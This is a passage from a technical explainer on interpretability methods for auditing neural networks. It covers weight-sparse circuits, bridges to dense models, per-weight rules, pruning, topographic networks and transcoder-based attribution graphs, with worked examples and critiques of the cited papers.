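where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A switch that is off freezes its node at its average activation over the training text. An on/off switch gives the procedure no hint about which way to move, because a small change to the number usually changes nothing, so the procedure borrows the slope of a smooth curve instead. At the end, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the loss on the task is 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Before measuring the loss, they also rescale the stripped model's output scores,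 and they admit that it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

On average over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model with a similar prediction error. The circuits passed a necessity test too, since removing their few nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. (A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), reproduced the main results but questioned whether the circuits match what the model really computes.)

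### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it chooses the quotation mark that closes a Python string. The closing mark must match the opening one, single or double, so the model has to store which kind opened the string.

The first MLP layer performs half of the computation, at the token with the opening quotation mark. One neuron has a positive activation for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

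An attention head in a later layer completes the computation. An attention head computes a key and a value for every token, and a query for the token it is processing. It multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is nearly constant.

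To see why this works, suppose, with invented numbers, that the string so far has five tokens, and that the product of query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the other four. The opening mark then gets a share of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%. Suppose also that the value is +1 at a double opening mark, −1 at a single one, and 0 at every other token. At the end of the string, the head then outputs about +0.97 if the opening mark was double, which raises the score of the double closing mark, or about −0.97 if it was single, which raises the score of the single closing mark.

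The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. An auditor could check the other 32 in an afternoon. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit from its edges alone, without examples of the task.

They also checked whether the parts keep their meaning outside the task. One residual entry that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, across all kinds of training text. They chose that entry because it was unusually clean, and some of the others are less so.

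### Counting brackets

In a harder task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. This is the model mentioned earlier that fails on long lists.

Three residual entries mark each opening bracket, and one channel of an attention head adds them up. The head attends almost equally to every token, so it roughly averages this sum over the text, and it writes the result to a residual entry that represents nesting depth. A second head turns the average into a yes or no. When the depth signal is weak, this head attends to a "sink", which contributes nothing. When the signal is strong enough, it writes a positive value that leads the model to output two closing brackets.

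Someone who knows this can work out how to fool the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each opening bracket counts as 1 and that the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, and the model closes it correctly. Adding a five-token comment before the list, with two unmatched opening brackets in it, raises the average to 3/15, or 0.2, and the model should wrongly write two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues tried a comment of this kind on the real model, and it made that mistake. The search for the circuit never used such inputs, so the correct prediction is good evidence that the description fits the full model. The long-list mistake also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

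However, the circuit is much less tidy than the one for quotation marks. The six channels in this description have 283 edges to the rest of the network. To keep the description short, Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have a further 1,217 edges. They treated some of these parts as duplicates and scaled up the parts they kept to compensate. They checked that the duplicates were redundant, but warn that careless use of the same method could hide superposition.

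### How quickly the circuits get harder to read

The third circuit they worked out tracks the type of a variable. A program sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string, and some lines later the model must follow the name with ".add" or "+=". One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the name comes up again, a second head finds the token carrying that name and copies the type from it.

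| Task | Edges between the main parts and the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without examples of the task, according to Gao and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting nested brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | It would likely be difficult |

A beginner in Python would find all three tasks easy, yet the number of edges to check rises from 41 to 1,500 across them. Three circuits from two models are too few to estimate how fast circuits grow, and Gao and colleagues picked these three because they looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. A loan decision depends on many more facts than a bracket-counting task does, so its circuit would presumably be far larger. Gao and colleagues expect "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviour in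 more capable models, even under optimistic assumptions.

### A circuit for a task is not a trace of a decision

Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". The search sets each switch once, for all prompts and all tokens in the task. The circuits are therefore more useful to a scientist studying how a model closes strings in general than to an auditor explaining one decision.

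A task circuit can include parts that did nothing in the case under audit. It can also lack parts that mattered only in that case, because the search accepts a circuit that does well on average. An auditor would at least have to run the case through the circuit and check that its answer matches the full model's.

The auditor would also have to turn the decision into a task by collecting or writing enough similar cases for the search. The results also depend on what the search substitutes for deleted activations. In one version of the variable task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in its type. If the search substituted activations from the other prompt, it would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, because that part does the same thing in both prompts. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues substitute averages over the training text.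 An auditor who compared pairs of loan applications this way could overlook every step that the two applications have in common.

### What weight sparsity costs

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They expect better training methods to reduce some of this gap, but much of it comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits designed for this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other circuits. Non-zero weights scattered across a matrix don't form solid blocks, so the fast circuits would mostly be multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models can never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody is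 likely to train a frontier model this way.

They also haven't kept the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists both the scaling problem and the amount of computing required as unsolved. The team's long-term goal is a fully interpreted model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in today's small models.

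Polysemantic nodes haven't disappeared either. In the more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, though much less than in dense models. Knowing that a node was on also isn't always enough. The depth signal in the bracket circuit takes one value outside a list, another in a flat list and a third in a nested one, so an explanation has to include the signal's size. Gao and colleagues tested how common this is by forcing every node in a circuit to take only two values. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. At a fixed width, circuits from models with more non-zero weights generally worked better under this restriction, while models with fewer had smaller circuits. Making a network as sparse as possible therefore doesn't make it easier to read in every respect.

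### Bridges to a dense model

Since companies will keep deploying dense models, Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, using translators called bridges. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

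Besides training for accurate translation, Gao and colleagues run mixed models, in which either the dense or the sparse model runs the first few layers, a bridge translates, and the other model runs the rest. They train the sparse model and the bridges so that each mixture gives nearly the same output as the dense model alone. Each mixture switches models only once, because a network with L layers has 2^L possible mixtures and training on all of them would be impractical.

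Two steering experiments, in which a researcher changes an activation to push the output in a chosen direction, tested the bridges. Both used a dense model and a sparse partner, each with four layers.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how the activation of the sparse model's channel for the type of mark would differ if the mark were single, then used the bridge to translate this difference into a change to the dense model's activations. As they strengthened this change, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.

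The other experiment used code ending in "return True", which needs a new line after it, whereas "while True" needs a colon. The paired sparse model had a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Pushing the dense model towards this channel's "while" value made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the quotation mark experiment.

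Both results show that a label from the sparse model can predict how a change will affect the dense one, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps when nobody interferes with it. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and chose the channels by hand. To save computing power, they suggest training sparse partners only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text in which a model deceives someone or refuses a request.

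Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix from a finished dense model as the product of two sparse matrices, which avoids training a second model. This creates a new set of units between the two matrices. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and an auditor can switch the units off one at a time. At the same accuracy, circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than circuits from several competing methods. The fit also took less than 1% of the text those methods needed.

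The method works on much larger models than weight-sparse training does, including Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. But in that model Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix and left the rest dense. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in the small version of GPT-2, and they had to retune the remaining weights because the approximation errors added up. An auditor who uses this method is also tracing an approximation of the model, and would have to check that it makes the same decision as the original.

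### Explaining one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues' circuits show what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines single weights on text like the model's training data, rather than on a chosen task.

The procedure sets one weight to zero, runs the model over the text, and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads those passages and writes about 100 short Python rules meant to predict when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best rule checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

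To score a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 100 units, and restoring it in those places reduces the rise to 10, the rule has recovered 90% of the effect. They then restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. If this recovers 5%, the score is 0.90, the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on how much text it covers excludes rules that always apply, which would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

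The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on new text. In the strictest version of the test, they scored the rule on ten further samples and counted the weight only if the rule's average score was reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on fresh text | Passed reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
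| Sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures leave out the weights that are exactly zero. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture. The sparse one did about six times as well on the strictest test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed reliably.

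Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed. Some may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since a rule can check for particular words nearby but not for whether a passage is about a person. Replacing Gemini with another language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what effect it has. An auditor could still use them to check a trace. If a supposed path runs through a weight at a word where, according to its rule, the weight has no effect, either the rule or the path is probably wrong.

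### Pruning a network after training

Pruning, which means deleting the smallest weights from a finished dense model, would take much less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. Engineers routinely do it to save memory. It also produces a weight-sparse network, so one might expect the network's circuits to be smaller too.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then retrained the model to recover some of its accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more distinct groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them. Zhang's measure of this separation rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

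Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. For each of 100 image classes, such as American alligator, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's classification of whether an image belonged to that class. When required to match their own models equally well, these sets contained 15.0% of all nodes in the dense model and 15.8% in each of the two pruned models. Retraining the dense model in the same way without pruning also made its circuits slightly larger, but this explained only part of the increase.

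The circuits shrank to about a third and a ninth of their former size when measured by number of weights, because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues report therefore calls for some caution, since it also counts edges, and any set of nodes has fewer edges in a network with fewer connections. Part of the difference may come from this way of counting, but that can't explain all of it, because one of their circuits needs only 12 nodes.

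Zhang also checked that the image circuits were real. After pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, the model's accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 image classes, restoring the weights in the class's circuit recovered 93% of the lost accuracy, compared with at most 42% when Zhang restored the same number of weights elsewhere.

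Zhang suspects that a network trained under a sparsity limit can organise its computation around that limit, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. This is plausible, but testing it would require training the same image model with sparse weights from the start.

Pruning can also make an existing trace wrong. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) starts from a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and 26 attention heads are mostly responsible for that answer. The full model preferred the right name in 94.8% of sentences.

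Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed whole heads or whole neurons and did not retrain. Removing the half of the heads with the smallest weights took out the heads that write the answer, and accuracy fell to 45.7%, close to guessing. Removing 30% of the neurons instead left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, which means the model ranked the wrong name higher most of the time. The heads that normally copy "Mary" still copied a name, but they attended to "John".

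The cause is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself about which neurons were removed. According to its method section, they were the ones with the smallest weights, but its explanation depends on the ones with the largest weights being gone. Retraining might also have repaired the damage. Still, an auditor who checked only that the 26 heads were present would have approved this model. An auditor who compared general prediction error would have approved it too, because its error was lower than that of a model with 30% of its heads removed at random. Yet that second model chose the right name about twice as often. A company that traces a model and then prunes it before release would need to trace it again.

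## Networks whose units are laid out in space

The neurons in an ordinary layer have no meaningful order. If a programmer swaps neurons 12 and 4,017, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same outputs. So an auditor who finds that neuron 4,017 responds to illness learns nothing about neuron 4,018, and has to search the whole layer for other neurons that respond to illness.

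In much of the brain's cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. One patch of human visual cortex responds mainly to faces, and another to scenes. Topographic networks imitate this layout with artificial units on a grid. Most of the work on them comes from researchers who want a better model of the brain, and only a few experiments have tested whether the layout makes a network easier to trace.

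### How training arranges the units

Giving a unit a position doesn't change what it computes, so designers usually add a second term to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + strength × spatial loss

The spatial loss falls as neighbouring units become more alike, either in their weights or in their activations.

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, compare weights. Take a layer with 100 inputs and 400 units, arranged on a grid of 20 by 20. The 400 weights that come from any one input then form a small picture, with one pixel per unit. Deb and colleagues blur each picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, and then compare it with the original:

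spatial loss = −(1/N) · Σ (Ci · Ci′) / (|Ci| |Ci′|)

Here Ci is the picture for input i, Ci′ is its blurred copy, and N is the number of pictures. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two pictures match apart from their overall brightness. Blurring hardly changes a picture whose weights vary gradually across the grid, so training can lower this loss by giving neighbours similar weights.

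A simpler version adds up the squared differences between neighbours:

spatial loss = Σ |wi − wj|²

Here wi is the list of unit i's incoming weights, and the sum runs over all pairs of adjacent units. Two neighbours with weights (1, 2) and (2, 2) add 1 to the loss. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) give this formula for their experiment in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether topography helps with tracing.

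Halving every weight cuts the squared differences to a quarter but leaves the cosine similarity unchanged. A network can therefore lower the squared-difference loss by shrinking its weights, without becoming any better organised.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, compare activations instead. Their language model has 784 units in each attention and MLP layer, on a grid of 28 by 28. For pairs of units in small neighbourhoods of the grid, they calculate how strongly the two activations correlate (r) and how close the units are (d, which shrinks with distance):

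spatial loss = ½ · (1 − corr(r, d))

This loss is lowest when the closest pairs are also the most correlated. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the positions differently in each layer, because otherwise the model lowered the loss by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricts the connections inside attention instead of using a spatial loss. Each number in a key is combined with a pool of neighbouring numbers from the query, and each output unit receives input only from units near it on the grid.

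### What the maps show and what they cost

In the image classifiers of Deb and colleagues, the clusters of units that respond most strongly to faces largely overlap with those for bodies and lie apart from those for scenes, much as in the brain. In their language models, some clusters of units combine words over short stretches of text and others over longer ones.

The cost depends on how strongly the designer enforces the layout. At the strongest setting, accuracy in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fell by 25% from the ordinary version. In a variant with the loss in only eight places, it fell by 3%. A small topographic language model scored about as well on grammar as its ordinary twin. The other two groups report these scores out of 100:

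| Model | Test | Ordinary version | Topographic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | BLiMP (grammar) | 76 | 71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE (mixed language tasks) | 65 | 68 |
| Topoformer, 1 layer | Sentiment of film reviews | 83 | 75 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE | 76.9 | 75.3 |

The Topoformer's loss in performance is slightly larger than the last row shows, because the Topoformer needs a single attention head per layer, and an ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1.

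Rathi and colleagues found clusters of units in TopoLM that respond more to nouns and others that respond more to verbs. They measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is close to 0 for a random scatter and close to 1 when neighbouring units nearly always respond alike. TopoLM scored 0.48, and a matching ordinary model scored 0.11.

An auditor should be careful with such maps, because they can look well organised and still reveal little about the distinction the auditor cares about. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, the ordinary model's score rose to 0.60, even though nobody had trained it to have a layout. They also tested the 16-layer Topoformer on nouns and verbs. Its map was even smoother than TopoLM's, at 0.66 without any blurring, but only about a tenth of its units had a statistically significant preference for either.

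The distinctions that show up tend to be broad. Binhuraib and colleagues found strong regional preferences for sentences about living or lifeless things, and for concrete or abstract sentences, but only weak preferences for finer contrasts, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject.

### Penalising long connections

TopoNets and TopoLM keep their dense connections. An earlier method, brain-inspired modular training, joins layout with weight sparsity. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, place every neuron in a plane, with the layers in rows, and add the cost of the wiring to the loss:

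loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ d · |w|

Here w is a connection's weight, d is its length, and λ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. A smaller term penalises the neurons' constants. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 adds the same penalty as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. Training therefore shrinks most weights to almost nothing and keeps the useful connections short. A neuron can still get stuck far from the neurons it is strongly connected to, so every 200 steps the procedure also looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that it can swap to shorten the wiring. These swaps don't change the network's output.

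The resulting networks are sparse enough to draw. When Liu and colleagues trained one to compute two unrelated formulas, it split into two parallel parts, each connected only to the inputs its formula uses. A reader can see the split in the diagram without running any test.

Another of their networks shows why an auditor should run the test anyway. It learned to add numbers that wrap around at 59, as hours wrap around at 12, and its diagram has three parallel branches. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, though someone looking only at the diagram might take two of them for spares. Liu and colleagues concluded that the branches work together in something like a vote.

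They report a modest drop in performance or none. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula grew about tenfold from a very low level. All these networks are tiny, and the longest experiment took two hours on a laptop chip.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether modular training helps an automatic search for circuits. The search used activation patching, which copies a unit's activation from one run of the network into another. To find neurons that detect closed loops, Nainani copied activations from an image of an 8 into a run on a 3, and from a 6 into a 5. According to the paper, modular training gave better and sparser circuits in less time than the alternatives. However, these circuits may not detect loops, because a neuron that helps tell an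 8 from a 3 in some other way would pass the same test.

### What a map could give an auditor

Suppose a topographic model refuses a loan, and the auditor finds an active unit that responds to illness. Its neighbours probably respond to related things, so the auditor can check them first. If these units form a compact region, the auditor can switch off the whole region and see whether the refusal changes. Each unit also has the same position for every applicant, which makes it easy to compare cases.

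The map doesn't show where the region's signal goes, because every layer in TopoLM has its own map. The position of an illness region in one layer therefore doesn't indicate which units in the next layer take input from it. To find those units, the auditor still has to go through the weights, and TopoLM has as many weights as any dense model.

The spatial layout doesn't show what the units represent either. Researchers name a region by comparing its responses to two sets of inputs, such as faces and objects, but the same units may also respond to many things in neither set. If neighbouring units have similar weights, they may well be polysemantic in similar ways. A region that is active during a decision may also have had no effect on it.

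Topography may make a trace longer. If sixteen neighbouring units do nearly the same job, a trace that lists individual units needs sixteen entries where one might have been enough, and removing one unit will have little effect because the other fifteen still do the job. The auditor would probably have to treat the region as a single step, which makes the trace shorter but coarser.

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) provides some evidence for this kind of redundancy. The researchers removed half of the units in selected regions of a topographic image model. The model still performed well when the units in a region had similar preferences, but not when their preferences varied. However, the uniform regions processed the edges of the image and the varied ones processed its centre, where the main object usually is, so part of the difference may be that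 the edges matter less.

### Patching the most active units

Ranka and colleagues asked directly whether topographic training makes circuits easier to find. They trained ViT-S, a small transformer that classifies images, on 100 classes from the ImageNet collection. They trained nine models, three from different random starting points at each strength of the spatial loss (0, 0.1 and 1).

For each of 20 classes, they picked the 16 units most active on images of that class. They copied these units' activations from an image of the class into a run on an image of another class, and measured how far the model's output scores moved. Then they did the same with 16 random units and divided the first result by the second.

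| Strength of the spatial loss | Effect of the 16 units relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units on the grid | Selectivity of single neurons (0 to 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

With the strongest spatial loss, the 16 units had 2.79 times the effect of random ones, compared with 1.68 times in the ordinary model. Single neurons became no more selective for particular classes, and accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points. Ranka and colleagues conclude that topographic training concentrates causal influence in "spatially local structures" without making individual neurons easier to interpret.

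The measured distances don't support the description "spatially local". Ranka and colleagues chose the units by activation and checked their positions only afterwards. At the strongest setting, the 16 units were 9.95 apart on average, 6.1% closer than in the ordinary model. Randomly chosen units on this 16 by 24 grid are 10.62 apart on average, while 16 units in a solid square block would be about 2.1 apart. The chosen units were therefore spread over nearly the whole grid, and an auditor who switched off a small area would have missed most of them.

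The rise from 1.68 to 2.79 may still be real, but it concerns the most active units, regardless of their position on the grid. To connect it to the layout, Ranka and colleagues would have needed to patch a compact block of units and compare the effect with that of patching equally active units scattered across the grid.

They also describe the units as "causally sufficient", which is too strong. They measured the size of the change in the scores but not its direction, so a patch that moved the model away from the right class would also count. They also didn't test the 16 units for sufficiency.

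The paper's p-value of below 0.0001 overstates the evidence because it treats the 20 classes in each of three models as 60 separate results. The comparison is between kinds of training, and only three models received each kind. When Ranka and colleagues compared the averages of those models, the p-value was 0.082, and they acknowledge that this comparison has too little data. In a smaller model called TinyViT, the ratio never rose above 1.42, and at the strongest setting it was 1.12, slightly below the 1.19 without any spatial loss.

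Another of their results is hard to interpret. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and report that the average number of active features per token fell from 1,274 to 1,134, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Yet they say these autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest of 2,048 features, in which case the average could not exceed 32. The paper's appendix describes a second kind of autoencoder, with no fixed limit, whose averages are close to the reported ones, so the main text may describe the wrong one. Either way, the reported averages mean that more than half of the features were active on a typical token, which is not very sparse. Differences in accuracy between the nine models also accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features.

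Finally, the experiment is probably weak evidence about TopoNets. Ranka and colleagues present their loss as the one from the TopoNets paper (which they credit to the wrong authors), but their formula uses the squared difference instead of the cosine similarity. They also apply it to attention weights, whereas Deb and colleagues used an MLP layer in their own image transformer. Ranka and colleagues may not even have run the formula they give, since penalising squared differences would normally make weights smaller, but the typical weight in the affected layers grew by 27%.

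### Suppressing the face region

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that gives better evidence that a region can matter. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an already trained model that accepts text, images and sound. They laid out all its layers on one continuous sheet and fine-tuned it on about 4,400 videos with a spatial loss like TopoLM's. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, did as well as the original on a test that combines images, sound and text (43.8% against 43.4%). If this result holds more widely, a company could add a spatial layout to a model it already has.

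AlKhamissi and colleagues located the face region by finding units that responded more to videos of faces than of objects. They then calculated the average difference between these units' activations on faces and on everything else. Adding this difference to 15% of the face units made the model report a face in nearly every video. Subtracting it from the most selective 10% reduced face recognition to nearly zero, while the model still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the body, scene or object units instead reduced face recognition only modestly.

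This is good evidence that those units affect the model's output. Subtracting the difference pushes the units' activity away from its pattern for faces and may give them values they would never normally take, so it isn't quite the same as switching them off. But general damage to the model would probably have affected the other categories too.

Whether the layout contributed anything is much less clear. AlKhamissi and colleagues also fine-tuned a matching model without the spatial loss. It had about as many face-selective units, which were equally selective but scattered across the sheet. They acknowledge that similar interventions work in models without topography. Compactness matters a great deal to neuroscientists because an electrode or magnetic pulse affects everything in one spot, but a program with a list of units can switch off a thousand scattered ones as easily as a thousand adjacent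 ones.

Topo-Omni's units were far more clustered than the twin's for faces and voices. The gap was much narrower for language, arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs, where an auditor of language models would most want clustering. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to having trained the layout on video and sound but tested these functions with text.

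## Tracing a dense network through a sparse substitute

Companies generally deploy language models that have neither a limit on their connections nor a spatial layout. To find a path in such a model, researchers often train a second network to imitate its MLP layers, using units that are rarely active and easier to name, and then trace the path through this substitute. (The bridges of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, pair a dense model with a complete sparse one.)

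The best-known version of this method comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used it to trace short prompts through an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### Training the substitute

A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input while keeping only a few of its own units, called features, active. It has many more features than the layer has neurons, so concepts that have to share neurons in the model can each have their own feature.

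Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. A feature's activation on a token is

a = JumpReLU(e · x)

where x is the token's residual stream at that layer and e is the feature's list of reading weights. JumpReLU passes the sum on if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. The substitute's output for layer ℓ is

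ŷℓ = Σ a · dℓ

where dℓ is the fixed vector that a feature writes at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all features at that layer or earlier. Training brings this output close to the real MLP output at every layer and penalises active features.

The largest substitute for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

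A cross-layer transcoder shortens the paths by letting features write to many layers. A dense model often strengthens a signal by repeating it over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer.

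An auditor has to do this training once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip.

They then replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model with the substitute and left the attention layers in place. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The test used only prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones. Still, an auditor who traced the substitute in this form would often be explaining an output that the original model did not give.

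### Forcing an exact match on one prompt

To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the substitute for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each head takes from each token. They also record the normalisation factors, which are the numbers the model divides the residual stream by to control its size. The substitute then uses these recorded values instead of computing its own.

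Finally, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the substitute's output for every layer and token, and add it back as a fixed error term. The adjusted substitute produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

Freezing these values also makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. The features replace the MLP layers' non-linear steps, and the remaining non-linear steps are fixed, so everything between two features is multiplication and addition. The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

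A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's sum would rise if the source's activation rose by 1. This weight covers every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but no route through a third feature. In full, it is

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ) · Jℓ · e(t)

where d(s,ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, Jℓ is the matrix that carries this through the frozen model to the target's layer and token, and e(t) is the target's list of reading weights. The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one before the target.

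Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. Multiplying activation by weight gives edges of +2 and −0.6. If a word in the prompt adds 0.3 directly and an error term adds 0.4, the target's sum is 2.1. The edges account for the whole sum, so the auditor can see exactly how much each source contributed.

An attribution graph combines all of this for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

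### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to build the acronym from the words.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an acronym that begins with N, also raise the score of "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

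A diagram with three paths is much simpler than the graph behind it. For example, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered here, so the researchers combined the features by hand into a group they call a supernode. They tried to automate this grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groups they needed.

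Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it first. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the scaled weights along each path from the node to the output, then add the results for all paths. With the usual settings, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%.

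Pruned graphs still often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The table shows what an auditor loses by pruning further, using results for another acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the influence comes from nodes other than error terms, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
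| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could check 27 nodes, but a graph that small omits much of the computation. The simplified diagrams of supernodes leave out even more, including necessary but uninteresting parts such as features for "this is a math problem". An auditor would have to measure whether those diagrams are sufficient for the output, which Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not do.

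### How much of the path ends in an error term

An error term has no inputs in the graph, so an auditor who follows a path back to one can go no further. Two scores measure how much this limits tracing. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error terms, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that an auditor can trace back to the prompt.

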